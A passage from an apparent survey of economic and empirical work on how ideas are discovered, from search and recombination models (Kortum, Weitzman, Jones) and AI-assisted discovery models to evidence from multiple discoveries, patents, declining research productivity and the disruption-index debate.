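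This version of the model assumes that each technique has a fixed quality from the start and that no discovery changes the odds for those that remain. The list of products is fixed too. Kortum adopted these assumptions for convenience. He wrote that he left out spillovers, where one discovery helps with the next, to keep the model simple, not because he thought them unimportant. The published *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* lets past research improve the distributions, but only within limits, because the model could not account for the fall in patents per researcher if spillovers were too strong.

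*Innovation as a search process*, a draft textbook section on the model, shows how growth depends on whether the distribution is fixed. With a fixed distribution and a constant number of researchers, growth falls towards zero. But growth can stay constant if researchers learn where to look, so that the worst technique they would try improves in step with the best one in use. For example, if the worst is always half as good as the best and the Pareto exponent is 2, one try in four will always be an improvement, and a constant workforce produces constant growth. The slowdown therefore comes from assuming that today's researchers draw from the same distribution as their predecessors, which a model of search need not assume.

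### Combining old ideas into new ones

Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones. He compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. Each successful new variety can then be used in later crosses.

If finding combinations were the only constraint, growth would accelerate in a way that no economy's growth has. Suppose a field starts with 100 ideas and 1% of all pairs yield a new idea. There are 4,950 pairs, so after one round the field has about 150 ideas. In each later round, researchers try the pairs that the last round made possible, and the total rises to 212, 324, 624, 2,044 and 20,980.

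But researchers have to test each combination to find out what it is good for. If the field can test only 1,000 pairs a round, it gains about ten ideas a round, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to generate ideas than by our ability to process them into usable form. When an economy spends a constant share of its output on processing ideas, its capacity to do so grows with output, and growth settles at a steady rate.

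Weitzman's set of possible ideas grows with each success, so it is closer to Kauffman's adjacent possible than to Kortum's unchanging distribution. The representation is still fixed, because every new idea combines earlier ones, and the original stock therefore determines which ideas can ever appear. The analogy with plant breeding illustrates this assumption but is not evidence for it.

### The best of K draws

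Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined the two models. Kortum's model needs a Pareto distribution, which has a thick tail (the part that holds the rare, very good draws). Jones asked whether growth could continue with a thinner tail if researchers drew from a rapidly growing number of combinations.

His answer rests on a theorem about the best of many draws. Let K be the number of independent draws, Z the best of them, and G(x) the chance that a single draw exceeds x. For any continuous distribution in which G falls steadily as x rises, Jones proves that as K grows,

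Pr[K × G(Z) ≥ m] → e^(−m) for every m ≥ 0.

Here G(Z) is the chance that the next draw beats the best so far. The theorem means that this chance is about 1/K times a random factor that averages one, whatever the distribution. This is because G(Z) is at least m/K only if all K draws miss the top m/K of the distribution. Each draw misses it with probability 1 − m/K, so all K miss it with probability (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows.

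The best of K draws grows about as fast as the value that a single draw has a 1/K chance of exceeding. In a Pareto distribution, this value is proportional to K^(1/β), so if the number of draws grows by a steady percentage each year, the best draw also grows by a steady percentage. The exponential distribution has a much thinner tail. With a mean of 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x), and the best of K draws grows only in proportion to ln K. Steady percentage growth in the number of draws then adds a fixed amount to the best draw each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

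This result changes when ideas are combinations of ingredients. In Jones's model, as in the example of the cook with 20 optional ingredients, N ingredients give 2 to the power N possible recipes, and the quality of each recipe is a separate draw. The natural logarithm of the number of recipes is about 0.69 times N. If quality follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, the best recipe has an expected quality of 14.4 with 20 ingredients and 28.3 with 40. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best recipe's quality eventually does too.

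This does not work for every distribution. With a normal distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows at half the rate of the number of ingredients. With a lognormal distribution, which has a thicker tail, quality growth keeps speeding up. With a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail than the normal, quality rises by only a fixed amount a year, even though the number of recipes grows so quickly.

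The 21st ingredient adds about a million recipes to the list and the 41st adds about 1.1 trillion, yet in the simplest version of the model a researcher processes either set in the same time. The model therefore almost eliminates Weitzman's limit, the capacity to process ideas. In slides that accompany the paper, Jones asks whether researchers could evaluate so many recipes, and suggests that perhaps only the good ones take time. He notes that chess players find the best line among a rapidly growing number of possibilities. But chess players can ignore most lines because positions resemble others they know. In Jones's model every recipe is an independent draw, so experience with one recipe gives no reason to skip another.

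Jones also defends the assumption that the distribution of productivities is fixed. He says it does not shift if we consider all the technologies that could ever be invented. The smartphone could not have come before electricity, radio and semiconductors, but in his view this only means that researchers must evaluate ingredients in a certain order. He thus justifies assuming fixed values by imagining a language that can already express every technology.

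That makes the whole collection fixed by definition. The model also requires the recipes people evaluate this century to have the same odds as those they evaluated last century, which a fixed collection does not guarantee. A pack of cards is fixed, but if somebody deals the low cards first, the later ones will be better.

The number of valuable new ideas each year could help to choose between the two models. With Kortum's thick tail, a constant number is enough for steady growth because each idea is a large improvement. With Jones's thin tail, improvements become proportionally smaller, so their number has to rise exponentially. Jones thinks counts of patents and papers favour his model, though he cautions that the meaning of a patent has changed over time.

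### What a thousand times more draws would yield

Suppose a field has made a million draws and machines now raise the number to a billion. By the formula for records, a million draws contain 14.4 records on average and a billion contain 21.3. The additional 999 million draws therefore yield roughly seven advances on average, whatever the distribution, though how much these advances are worth depends on its tail.

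| How values are distributed | Best of a million draws | Best of a billion draws |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 (expected best) | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean (median best) | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Exponential with mean 1 (expected best) | 14.4 | 21.3 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 (median best) | about 1,200 | about 38,000 |

If values cannot exceed 1, the best value barely rises, because a million draws already came very close to the limit. In the exponential case, each record beats the last by 1 on average, so seven more records add about seven points, an increase of just under half. In the Pareto case, each record multiplies the best value, and about seven of them raise it roughly 32-fold. Doubling the best value takes about four times as many draws in the Pareto case, while in the exponential case it takes roughly the square of the number of draws,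 from a million to more than a trillion.

An exponent of 2 may also be too optimistic. In Kortum's model, the exponent determines how much productivity responds to the total amount of past research. Economists have estimated this response from data on industries and firms. Kortum reports that a 1% increase in accumulated research generally went with a productivity increase of less than 0.1%, which implies an exponent above 10. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in accumulated research would at most double productivity. The same estimates imply that industrial research caused only 10–20% of observed productivity growth, so either most growth came from elsewhere or the estimates are too low.

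Nobody can observe the tail directly from past discoveries, because the part that matters lies beyond the best of them. A million draws from the exponential distribution have about a three in four chance of containing nothing above 15, so a searcher who has found nothing above 15 after a million draws cannot tell whether better values exist. A billion draws should raise the best value to about 21 if the distribution continues, but no number of draws will exceed 15 if some physical limit cuts it off there.

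We cannot infer from past growth alone whether the distribution of ideas has a thick or thin tail. Kortum's and Jones's models can both reproduce steady growth, Kortum's with a thick tail and a moderate increase in the number of draws, and Jones's with a thin tail and an explosive increase. To infer the tail from the growth rate, we would need to know how many draws researchers have made, and we have no statistics on how many ideas people have considered and dropped.

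### When nearby ideas have related values

In all these models, trying one technique gives no information about the others. Other economists have placed ideas on a map where nearby ideas have similar values.

One such map is Steven Callander's 2011 model of product innovation, which Gans (2025) describes in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*. Designs lie along a line, and their outcomes follow a Brownian motion, which is a random walk with extremely small steps. If a firm knows the outcome of one design, its best guess for a design at distance d is the same outcome, with a variance of d. Designs further from familiar ones therefore have a wider range of likely outcomes, both better and worse.

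The best guess for the outcome of a design between two known ones lies on the straight line that joins their outcomes. If the known designs are X apart, the variance of the outcome at a distance d from either one is d(X − d)/X. For designs that are 4 apart, the variance is 0.75 at a distance of 1 and reaches 1 halfway between them. Knowing the outcomes of designs outside the gap would not improve the guess, because the steps of a random walk are independent.

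Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider applied the same map to science in *A Quest for Knowledge* (2025). Each point on the line is a question with one answer. People base decisions on known answers or on guesses from the nearest ones, and they do not act when a guess is too uncertain. A discovery is valuable because it makes guesses about nearby questions more precise.

This makes a moderately novel question the best choice. Suppose an exact answer is worth 1, each unit of variance reduces that value by 1, and science has answered only one question. Answering a second question at a distance of 1 from the first adds 0.83 to the total value of knowledge, because people could already guess much of what it reveals. A distance of 3 adds 1.5, the maximum. A distance of 4 adds 1.33, and a very remote answer adds only about 1, because it leaves a wide gap in which nobody knows enough to act.

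Research also costs more when the answer is uncertain, since there are more possibilities to check. In the example, a scientist who takes this cost into account will choose a distance below 3, or about 2 if research is expensive. Gans reports that Carnehl and Schneider find that scientists generally choose less novel questions than would be best for society.

The models of Callander and of Carnehl and Schneider both use a fixed representation, because the points, their order on the line, and the outcome or answer at each point are set from the start. The value of an answer can still change, because it depends on which neighbouring answers people already have. Gans adopts the same map partly for convenience, since Brownian motion keeps the calculations simple, but he also argues that it captures how knowledge builds up gradually. The map leaves out advances that change which questions are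 close together, as Maxwell's equations did for electricity and light.

### An AI that fills the gaps

Gans adds an AI to this map. It answers questions perfectly if they lie between known answers that are close enough together, but it cannot answer questions that lie beyond the known answers. If scientists know the effects of a drug at 10 mg and 50 mg, for example, the AI can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

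Such a tool can make research more or less adventurous, depending on how large a gap it can fill. Suppose a scientist without AI would choose a question at a distance of 2 from the known one. If the AI can fill only gaps of up to 0.2, she ignores it, because so small a step would add little knowledge. If it can fill gaps of up to 1.5, she shortens her step to 1.5, because the AI then answers every question in between. If it can fill gaps of up to 5, she lengthens her step to 5. Gans regards even the shorter step as a gain in efficiency, because people can make perfect decisions throughout the gap.

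The AI is hard to reconcile with the map, however, because the two ends of a gap in a Brownian motion do not determine what lies between them. Reasoning from known answers therefore cannot remove the uncertainty. An AI that removes it must have other data or exploit regularities that the model leaves out. Gans's example of successful interpolation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which learned from a large collection of known structures. Its success suggests that proteins have more structure than a random walk.

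The other half of Gans's assumption is that AI cannot reach beyond existing knowledge. He justifies this by citing critics who say language models recombine what they have read, which is a claim about the models of early 2025. If an AI could also suggest answers outside the known range, the scientist would have less reason to place her discoveries where the AI's range ends.

### Where intelligence can replace testing

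In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a blog post marked as a draft, Cunningham sorts landscapes into random, rugged and regular, and asks where AI would speed up discovery.

In a random landscape every value is an independent draw, as in Kortum's model. A searcher needs no intelligence beyond remembering what has been tried, and AI helps only if it makes tests cheaper or faster. Cunningham's examples include discovering new species and reading the exact sequence of a genome. He also points out the odd implication that, under random search, a caveman would have been as likely as a software engineer to discover the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Jones avoids this implication with a rule that ingredients come in a certain order.

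In a rugged landscape, nearby points have correlated values, as in Callander's model. Here too Cunningham expects intelligence to matter little, because the best prediction for an untried point depends only on its nearest neighbours and is simple to calculate. In a regular landscape, some hidden structure connects distant points, so every past result can improve the prediction for an untried one. An intelligent searcher can then infer many results without testing. His examples are protein folding and the search for candidate drugs, and elsewhere in the post he notes that we can use Newtonian mechanics to predict whether any bridge will stand.

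Cunningham concludes, much as Newell and Simon had, that intelligence can replace testing only where there is structure to infer. Some of his classifications are less convincing. For example, he puts plant breeding in the random group, but selecting the best plants improves a crop only because offspring resemble their parents.

The draft also contradicts itself about rugged landscapes. An older introduction, still on the page, predicts rapid progress on them if AI can reveal the landscape. Besides predicting results, a searcher has to choose what to test. In Callander's model, as Cunningham summarises it, firms consider only the next product and can get stuck at a local peak. Cunningham notes that nobody has worked out the best strategy for a firm that looks further ahead, so a cleverer searcher might still gain by choosing better tests.

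Cunningham treats the landscape as an unknown but fixed function, though he mentions as an exception that a phrase or cartoon character can become more attractive once people know it. He also assumes that the arrangement of points in the landscape is given, but whether the landscape looks random or regular depends partly on how the points are represented. Neighbours in an alphabetical list of drugs have nothing in common, but if a chemist arranges the same drugs by molecular structure, neighbours often have similar effects. A searcher who finds such an arrangement can infer results instead of testing for them in a landscape that seemed random before.

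### A better order for the tests

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, modelled AI as a way of deciding what to test first. An innovator has a list of possible designs, such as molecules that might become a drug, and a predictive model that gives each design a probability of success. Because every test costs the same and every success is worth the same, the best strategy is to test the most probable designs first. The innovator stops at the first success, or when the next test would cost more than its expected return.

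Suppose a company has 100 molecules and expects two of them to work. A working molecule is worth $1 million and a test costs $50,000. If the company cannot tell the molecules apart, each has a 2% chance of working, so the first test would return only $20,000 on average and the company tests nothing. A better predictive model then gives the top four molecules chances of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and all the others less than 5%. The company now tests up to four in that order, stopping when one works. If the results are independent, it finds a drug 52% of the time, needs 2.8 tests on average and makes an expected profit of about $383,000. The gain comes entirely from testing the same molecules in a better order.

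Better rankings make the speed of testing more important. If each test takes a year, testing four molecules one after another may take four years. The company could test all four at once and finish in one year, but it would then pay for four tests even if the first molecule works. Agrawal and colleagues show that faster tests benefit sequential testing more than parallel testing. They warn that the gains from AI may not appear without large investments in testing capacity. In their model, testing an unpromising design can also be worthwhile if the result improves later predictions.

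Agrawal and colleagues defend their model's fixed representation as a description of how scientists were using AI at the time, when programs searched spaces of molecules, amino acid sequences or lines of code that people had already defined. They add that a model of combining ideas might suit an AI that came close to human general intelligence. They do not claim that the assumption of a fixed representation holds for science as a whole.

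*AI in Science* (2026) widens the model by dividing research into four stages: posing a question, finding an idea, designing candidates and testing them. The productivity of science is the product of the productivities of these stages, so a gain in any one stage raises the total by the same factor. The possible gain from posing questions is limited, because that stage's productivity is the probability that a team comes up with a question in a given period, which cannot exceed 1. A team that already finds a question half the time can at most double its output by improving this stage.

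In Agrawal and colleagues' model, scientists find new ideas by searching combinations of existing ones. Twenty ideas have about a million combinations, but the model assumes that scientists effectively search a number proportional to the number of ideas, in this case about 14. Agrawal and colleagues say they chose such strong assumptions to keep the model tractable and consistent with a standard equation for growth. The equation does not explain how scientists narrow a million combinations down to 14. They suggest that this may take human judgment, which they expect to remain hard for AI for roughly the next ten years.

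## What records of papers, patents and repeated discoveries show

Economic models of research have to make assumptions about how good the untried ideas are. Historians, sociologists and economists can also study records of the ideas people have found. If possible discoveries form a common stock, different people should sometimes find the same one, and new discoveries should take more effort as the stock shrinks. Both of these happen, but they also have other explanations.

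### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to Kelly's *Convergence* (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives some of the best-known examples: Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone at nearly the same time.

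Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called these cases "multiples". He argued that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough scientists are paying attention to the problem. Two years earlier he had proposed a stronger hypothesis, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that discoveries made only once need a special explanation. Merton still saw a role for genius, because he thought that it would take a considerable number of other scientists to eventually make the same discoveries as one great scientist.

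Multiples are good evidence that scientists of the same period share a set of reachable next steps. In the 1840s John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted the position of Neptune. They used the same Newtonian mechanics to explain the same irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could have made that prediction a century earlier, because astronomers did not discover Uranus until 1781. If every idea had always been equally open to discovery, the repeats would be scattered across the centuries, but many of the famous ones fall within a few years of each other. (There are exceptions. Botanists rediscovered Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900, 34 years after he published them.)

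Two scientists who start from the same knowledge will often take the same next step, whether the space of ideas is fixed or grows with each discovery, as in Kauffman's adjacent possible. This evidence therefore does not show that the space is fixed.

Repeated discoveries are stronger evidence for a fixed space of ideas when the discoverers had little in common. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland independently found what we now call the Bernoulli numbers, and their results appeared in 1712 and 1713, after both had died. *Progression of the Inevitable* adds that early technologies appeared in a similar order on continents that had little or no contact. A shared education cannot explain such cases, so mathematics and the properties of materials must have led people to the same results. But Seki and Bernoulli had also both asked how to add up powers of whole numbers. Their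 agreement shows that this question has a fixed answer, but it does not show that all future questions are fixed.

The number of multiples also depends on what counts as the same idea, which social scientists have debated for decades, according to INSEAD Knowledge. The usual lists treat calculus as one discovery made independently by Newton and Leibniz. If we count representations rather than results, they made two discoveries, because they used different notations. Mathematicians mostly adopted Leibniz's notation because it was easier to work with.

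### Whether chance explains the counts

The historian Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to blindfolded people picking apples from a tree. Several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others, purely by luck. If each person is equally likely to reach for any apple and chooses independently, the share of apples that exactly k people reach for approximately follows the Poisson distribution, e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where m is the average number of people per apple.

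In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared this formula with data on 579 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. The formula fits the data well if the average is about 0.8 discoverers per possible discovery.

| Independent discoverers | Multiples counted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 449 | 435 |
| 3 | 104 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 1 |

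With the same average, about 1,090 other possible discoveries would have had one discoverer and about 1,360 would have had none. Nearly half of all possible discoveries would therefore never have been made, so multiples can be common even if no particular discovery is inevitable.

The fit does not support a fixed space over a growing one, because Simonton's calculation starts by assuming a pool of equally likely discoveries. The estimate of 1,360 missed discoveries depends on the same assumption. If the pool also contained 10,000 very hard discoveries, each with an average of 0.01 discoverers, they would add about half a multiple to the table, so nobody could tell from the counts whether they existed. The calculation also assumes that people make discoveries independently of one another, which is doubtful. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that news of a discovery stops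 other people from working on it, which reduces the number of multiples.

### Old parts in new combinations

Patents provide a much larger record. Examiners at the US Patent Office describe what is new about each invention with one or more codes from a list of about 161,000. One code, for example, stands for using superconductors above 30 kelvin to measure or test physical properties. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues treated each code as a technology and traced it through patents from 1790 to 2010.

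Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, but new combinations kept pace with patents. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of new patents used a combination that no earlier patent had used, and the rest reused an old one. Inventions also became more complex. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% today.

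Many combinations remain untried. The codes form about 13 billion pairs, and the Patent Office had granted fewer than ten million patents by 2010. Most of these pairs are probably worthless. Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. Inventors do not choose combinations at random, since a random search of so large a space would almost never repeat one, and inventors do so 40% of the time.

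The slowdown in new codes is weaker evidence that inventors are running out of new technologies. When examiners add a code, they also apply it to older patents that fit. A technology therefore dates from its earliest patent, even if nobody recognised it as distinct until decades later. Some recent technologies may not have their own codes yet. The codes can also miss a conceptual change. Of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA, which opened up genetic engineering, 20 come from the same broad class, so by Youn and colleagues' measure of distance the patent mostly combined closely related technologies.

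Drug molecules have parts that are easier to define. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) broke 13,786 anti-allergic drugs down into their functional groups, the clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves in the body. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data contained, and as a recombination if it joins known groups in a way that is new to its firm. The remaining drugs reuse one of their firm's own combinations.

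Between 1990 and 2010 the novel share fell from 20% to 8% and the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%, while firms continued to patent roughly 650 drugs a year. Part of the fall in novelty may be due to the data's limited coverage before 1985. A group that chemists had used in an unrecorded older drug would look new when it first appeared in the data, and such errors become rarer as more drugs are recorded. The definition of recombination is also broad. If the combination must be new to the whole market, the average share of recombinations over the period falls from 79% to 65%.

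Teng also fitted a model of economic growth to these data. Without recombination, growth in the model is 80% lower at first and eventually stops. The model assumes that as the stock of known groups grows, a group that is new to one firm is increasingly likely to be known already to another. Growth eventually stops because the model assumes that new ingredients run low, so the result is not independent evidence that they do.

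Any such measure depends on the choice of parts. Every drug would have counted as a recombination of carbon, hydrogen and a few other elements if Teng had divided the drugs into atoms, and every new molecule would have counted as novel if he had treated each molecule as a single part. The share of recombinations measures how often inventors reuse the parts on a particular list, but it cannot show that the list contains everything they will ever need.

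Scientific papers have no agreed list of parts, so Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee, Michael Stringer and Ben Jones used the journals each paper cited as a substitute. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013) compared how often pairs of journals appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers with how often they would do so by chance. Papers that combined mostly conventional pairs with a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. This suggests that successful researchers search mostly near familiar knowledge and occasionally far from it, although better scientists may simply be more willing to cite unusual work. A paper with an ordinary reference list can also introduce a concept that changes its field.

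### An urn that gains new colours

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) turned Kauffman's idea that the adjacent possible grows with each discovery into a model with testable predictions. The model uses an urn of balls in different colours. Someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and returns it with ρ more balls of the same colour, so that colour becomes more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 balls in new colours, which represent the possibilities that a novelty opens up.

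The model predicts how quickly novelties appear. Let D be the number of different colours drawn after t draws. Each novelty uses up one untouched colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn eventually holds about νD untouched balls. If ρ is larger than ν, most draws repeat old colours, and the urn holds about ρt balls. The chance that the next draw is new is therefore about νD/(ρt), so D grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ), a pattern called Heaps' law. When ν is 1 and ρ is 2, for example, four times as many draws yield twice as many novelties. If ν is larger than ρ, D grows in direct proportion to t.

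The extra colours make novelties appear faster in the model. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) points out that in an older urn, where new colours appear but do not bring others with them, the number of novelties grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws.

Tria and colleagues found Heaps' law in four collections of data. The exponent, which corresponds to ν/ρ, was 0.45 for new words in Project Gutenberg books, 0.77 for contributors' first edits to Wikipedia pages and 0.78 for tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us. On the music site Last.fm it was 0.68 for songs and 0.56 for artists. They also checked whether related items come in bursts, as expected if one novelty leads to another. Songs by the same artist, for example, were closer together in the listening records than in randomly shuffled versions. A second version of the urn, which favours colours related to the last one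 drawn, reproduced this clustering.

However, a large fixed space can produce the same growth curve, as Tria and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement. Suppose that every item is on a list from the start and that the chance of drawing an item falls with the square of its rank. After t draws, the items likely to have come up at least once are roughly the first √t on the list, so quadrupling the number of draws again doubles the number of novelties. A finite list must run out eventually, but with a million items the curve would not flatten much until around a trillion draws.

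Tria and colleagues object that independent draws are a strong and sometimes unrealistic assumption, and the clustering in their data supports them. But a search over a fixed space can also produce clusters if the searcher moves between neighbouring items. Iacopo Iacopini, Staša Milojević and Vito Latora showed this in 2018 with a model of a walker on a fixed network of concepts, which becomes more likely to follow a link each time it uses it. The model reproduced both Heaps' law and the clusters, and they applied it to the growth of concepts in several scientific fields.

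In the music data, a novelty is a song that is new to the listener, who may be exploring a catalogue that other people recorded years ago. *Damping effect in innovation processes* (2021) notes that we can see the expanding urn as one that contains infinitely many colours from the start. We therefore cannot tell from the growth curve whether the space is expanding or was always there.

### More researchers for each advance

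If researchers are using up a fixed stock of ideas, each advance should take more work. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the number of researchers. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

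The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but Bloom and colleagues found that by the 2010s keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. Across the US economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They found that research productivity had also fallen in agriculture and medicine.

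These figures depend on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of a 1971 chip added about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with ten billion adds ten billion. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. Bloom and colleagues used percentages because they were testing growth theories in which a constant number of researchers produces a constant percentage growth rate. Their results are strong evidence against those theories, but they do not show why the required effort rises.

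The fishing-out effect is one explanation, and Kortum's model predicts such a rise. Another is the burden of knowledge. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom) argued in 2009 that as knowledge accumulates, researchers must learn more before they can add to it, so they start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. He found all three trends among US inventors, whose age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. A shrinking stock of ideas would not by itself explain why inventors start later. But both explanations can be true, because a field may have fewer easy ideas left and also take longer to learn.

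Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu propose that the average ability of researchers has fallen. When a country employs few researchers, they tend to be the people with the most talent for research. As the profession expands, it draws in less talented people, so output per researcher falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before. Bloom and colleagues' measure allows for this only as far as pay reflects research ability, because it counts a researcher with twice the pay as two researchers.

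Institutions may also direct researchers towards less productive work. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. In later work with Christian Fons-Rosen, Azoulay and Graff Zivin found that after an eminent life scientist died early, outsiders published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Those fields apparently contained good ideas that outsiders could have pursued earlier but had not. These studies show that institutions matter, but not that they have worsened steadily enough to explain a 41-fold decline.

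The explanations have different implications for a faster searcher. Machines that learn a field in a day would largely escape the burden of knowledge, and copies of one excellent researcher would not dilute average ability. But neither would add to the stock of ideas, if that is what is running low. Bloom and colleagues' totals cannot separate these causes, and ideas may not be what has become scarce. Fort and colleagues (2025), whom Teng cites, find that each researcher now produces more patents, while a given amount of patenting brings less growth.

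### Whether science has become less disruptive

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk tried to measure the character of new work rather than the effort behind it. In *Nature* in 2023, they reported that papers and patents had become much less disruptive, meaning less likely to displace the work they built on. They studied about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index, which uses later citations:

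CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six papers cite only the new paper within five years, two cite both and two cite only its references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. The index ranges from 1, when all the later papers cite only the new paper, to −1, when they all cite both. Between 1945 and 2010, the average index for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field examined.

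Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. A fault in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with this score from the original charts, though they remained in the averages. Holst and colleagues inspected 100 papers with the maximum score and no recorded references, and found that 93 did cite earlier work. Such errors became less common over time, which lowered the average score. When the team removed the papers with a score of 1, the decline almost disappeared. For patents, it shrank but remained.

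Removing every paper with the maximum score may also remove some that really were disruptive, and the main data for papers did not identify those with no references. But Holst and colleagues found the same result in a second database that did identify them. They also shuffled the citations at random while keeping each paper's number of references, and the average index still fell in much the same way.

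Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' data contained three times as many works without references as their own, and that the decline persists even in the critics' regression model. They added that nearly 100 studies have found a decline, some without using citations. Many of these studies share databases and methods, so they are not all independent. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of the literature, includes a study of more than six million patents in which the CD index fell steadily but a measure based on the patents' text rose and fell with the economy.

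Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, object to the index itself because citing is a complex social practice. A scientist may cite an older paper out of habit or courtesy, or leave it out because everyone knows it. Reference lists have also grown longer, so later authors have more chances to cite one of a paper's references, which lowers that paper's score.

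The missing references make the original figure of a more than 90% decline unreliable, although some decline may be real. Even a real decline would not show that science is running out of new concepts. One study found that papers were 39% more likely to be disruptive when their authors' topic switching was one standard deviation higher, and that scientists now switch less. They may be finding fewer surprises because they search closer to what they already know.

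### Ideas that left no record

These records consist almost entirely of successes. Teng's database contains drugs that firms patented or announced, but may miss candidates that failed early and went undocumented. If two technologies have never appeared together in the patent record, the combination may be useless, somebody may have tried it and given up, or nobody may have thought of it. The patent codes look the same in all three cases, even though each case implies something very different about how much a better searcher could find.

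The argument from repeated discoveries has the same gap. Merton noted that we know who made a discovery but usually not how many others worked on the problem and failed. If three of the five people who tried a problem solved it, it was probably easy to solve, but if only three of five thousand did, the discovery may have depended on having so many people at work. Merton worried that funding agencies could prevent seemingly inevitable discoveries by supporting only one team per problem to avoid duplication.

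## Experiments in which people and machines rediscover known results

An experimenter who gives a solved problem to people or programs that do not know the solution can count the failed attempts that historical records leave out. The experimenter can also easily check whether they found the right answer, which is rarely easy in research on open problems.

An experimenter who knows the answer also knows which measurements matter. If the original discoverer had to work that out, an experiment that provides those measurements may omit the hardest part of the discovery. Participants then only have to search within a representation the experimenter has supplied.

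### A key with an unknown function

In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), the psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar taught 20 students to program a toy tank called BigTrak with instructions such as "forward 5" or "fire 2", then asked them to find out what a key marked RPT did. The students could guess that it repeated something, but did not know what the number after it meant.

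The number in RPT 2 selects which part of the program to repeat, so the command repeats the last two instructions once. Most students first assumed that the number was a count, and that RPT 2 would repeat either the whole program or the last instruction twice. They could not reach the correct rule just by trying different counts.

Some experiments distinguish between the three possible rules for RPT much better than others. If the program is "forward 1, RPT 1", the tank moves forward once more under all three rules. If the program is three different instructions, A, B and C, followed by RPT 2, the tank runs ABC and then does ABCABC if RPT repeats everything twice, CC if it repeats the last instruction twice, and BC if it repeats the last two instructions once.

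Klahr and Dunbar concluded that people search two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. All but one of the students in their study solved the problem. Klahr and Dunbar classed seven students as theorists, who thought of the right kind of rule before an experiment had revealed it, and 13 as experimenters, who got it from their results. The theorists took about half as long as the experimenters and ran about half as many experiments.

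The experiment supports Newell and Simon's view that people can search for a representation, since ordinary students changed theirs within minutes. However, the students already understood the idea of selecting the last two items on a list and only had to apply it to the key, whereas a scientist may need a concept that nobody has yet formed.

In *SHELDON*, Joshi, Shethia and Lam (2026) built an AI reasoning system on the same two-space idea. It uses a language model to propose hypotheses and gather observations, stores them separately, and looks for observations that no current hypothesis explains. One task was to find out why an online service had failed. While checking one hypothesis, the system found that errors in charging customers had begun at 20:35. While checking another, it found an "invalid token" message. It then used both observations to form a new hypothesis about a payment failure.

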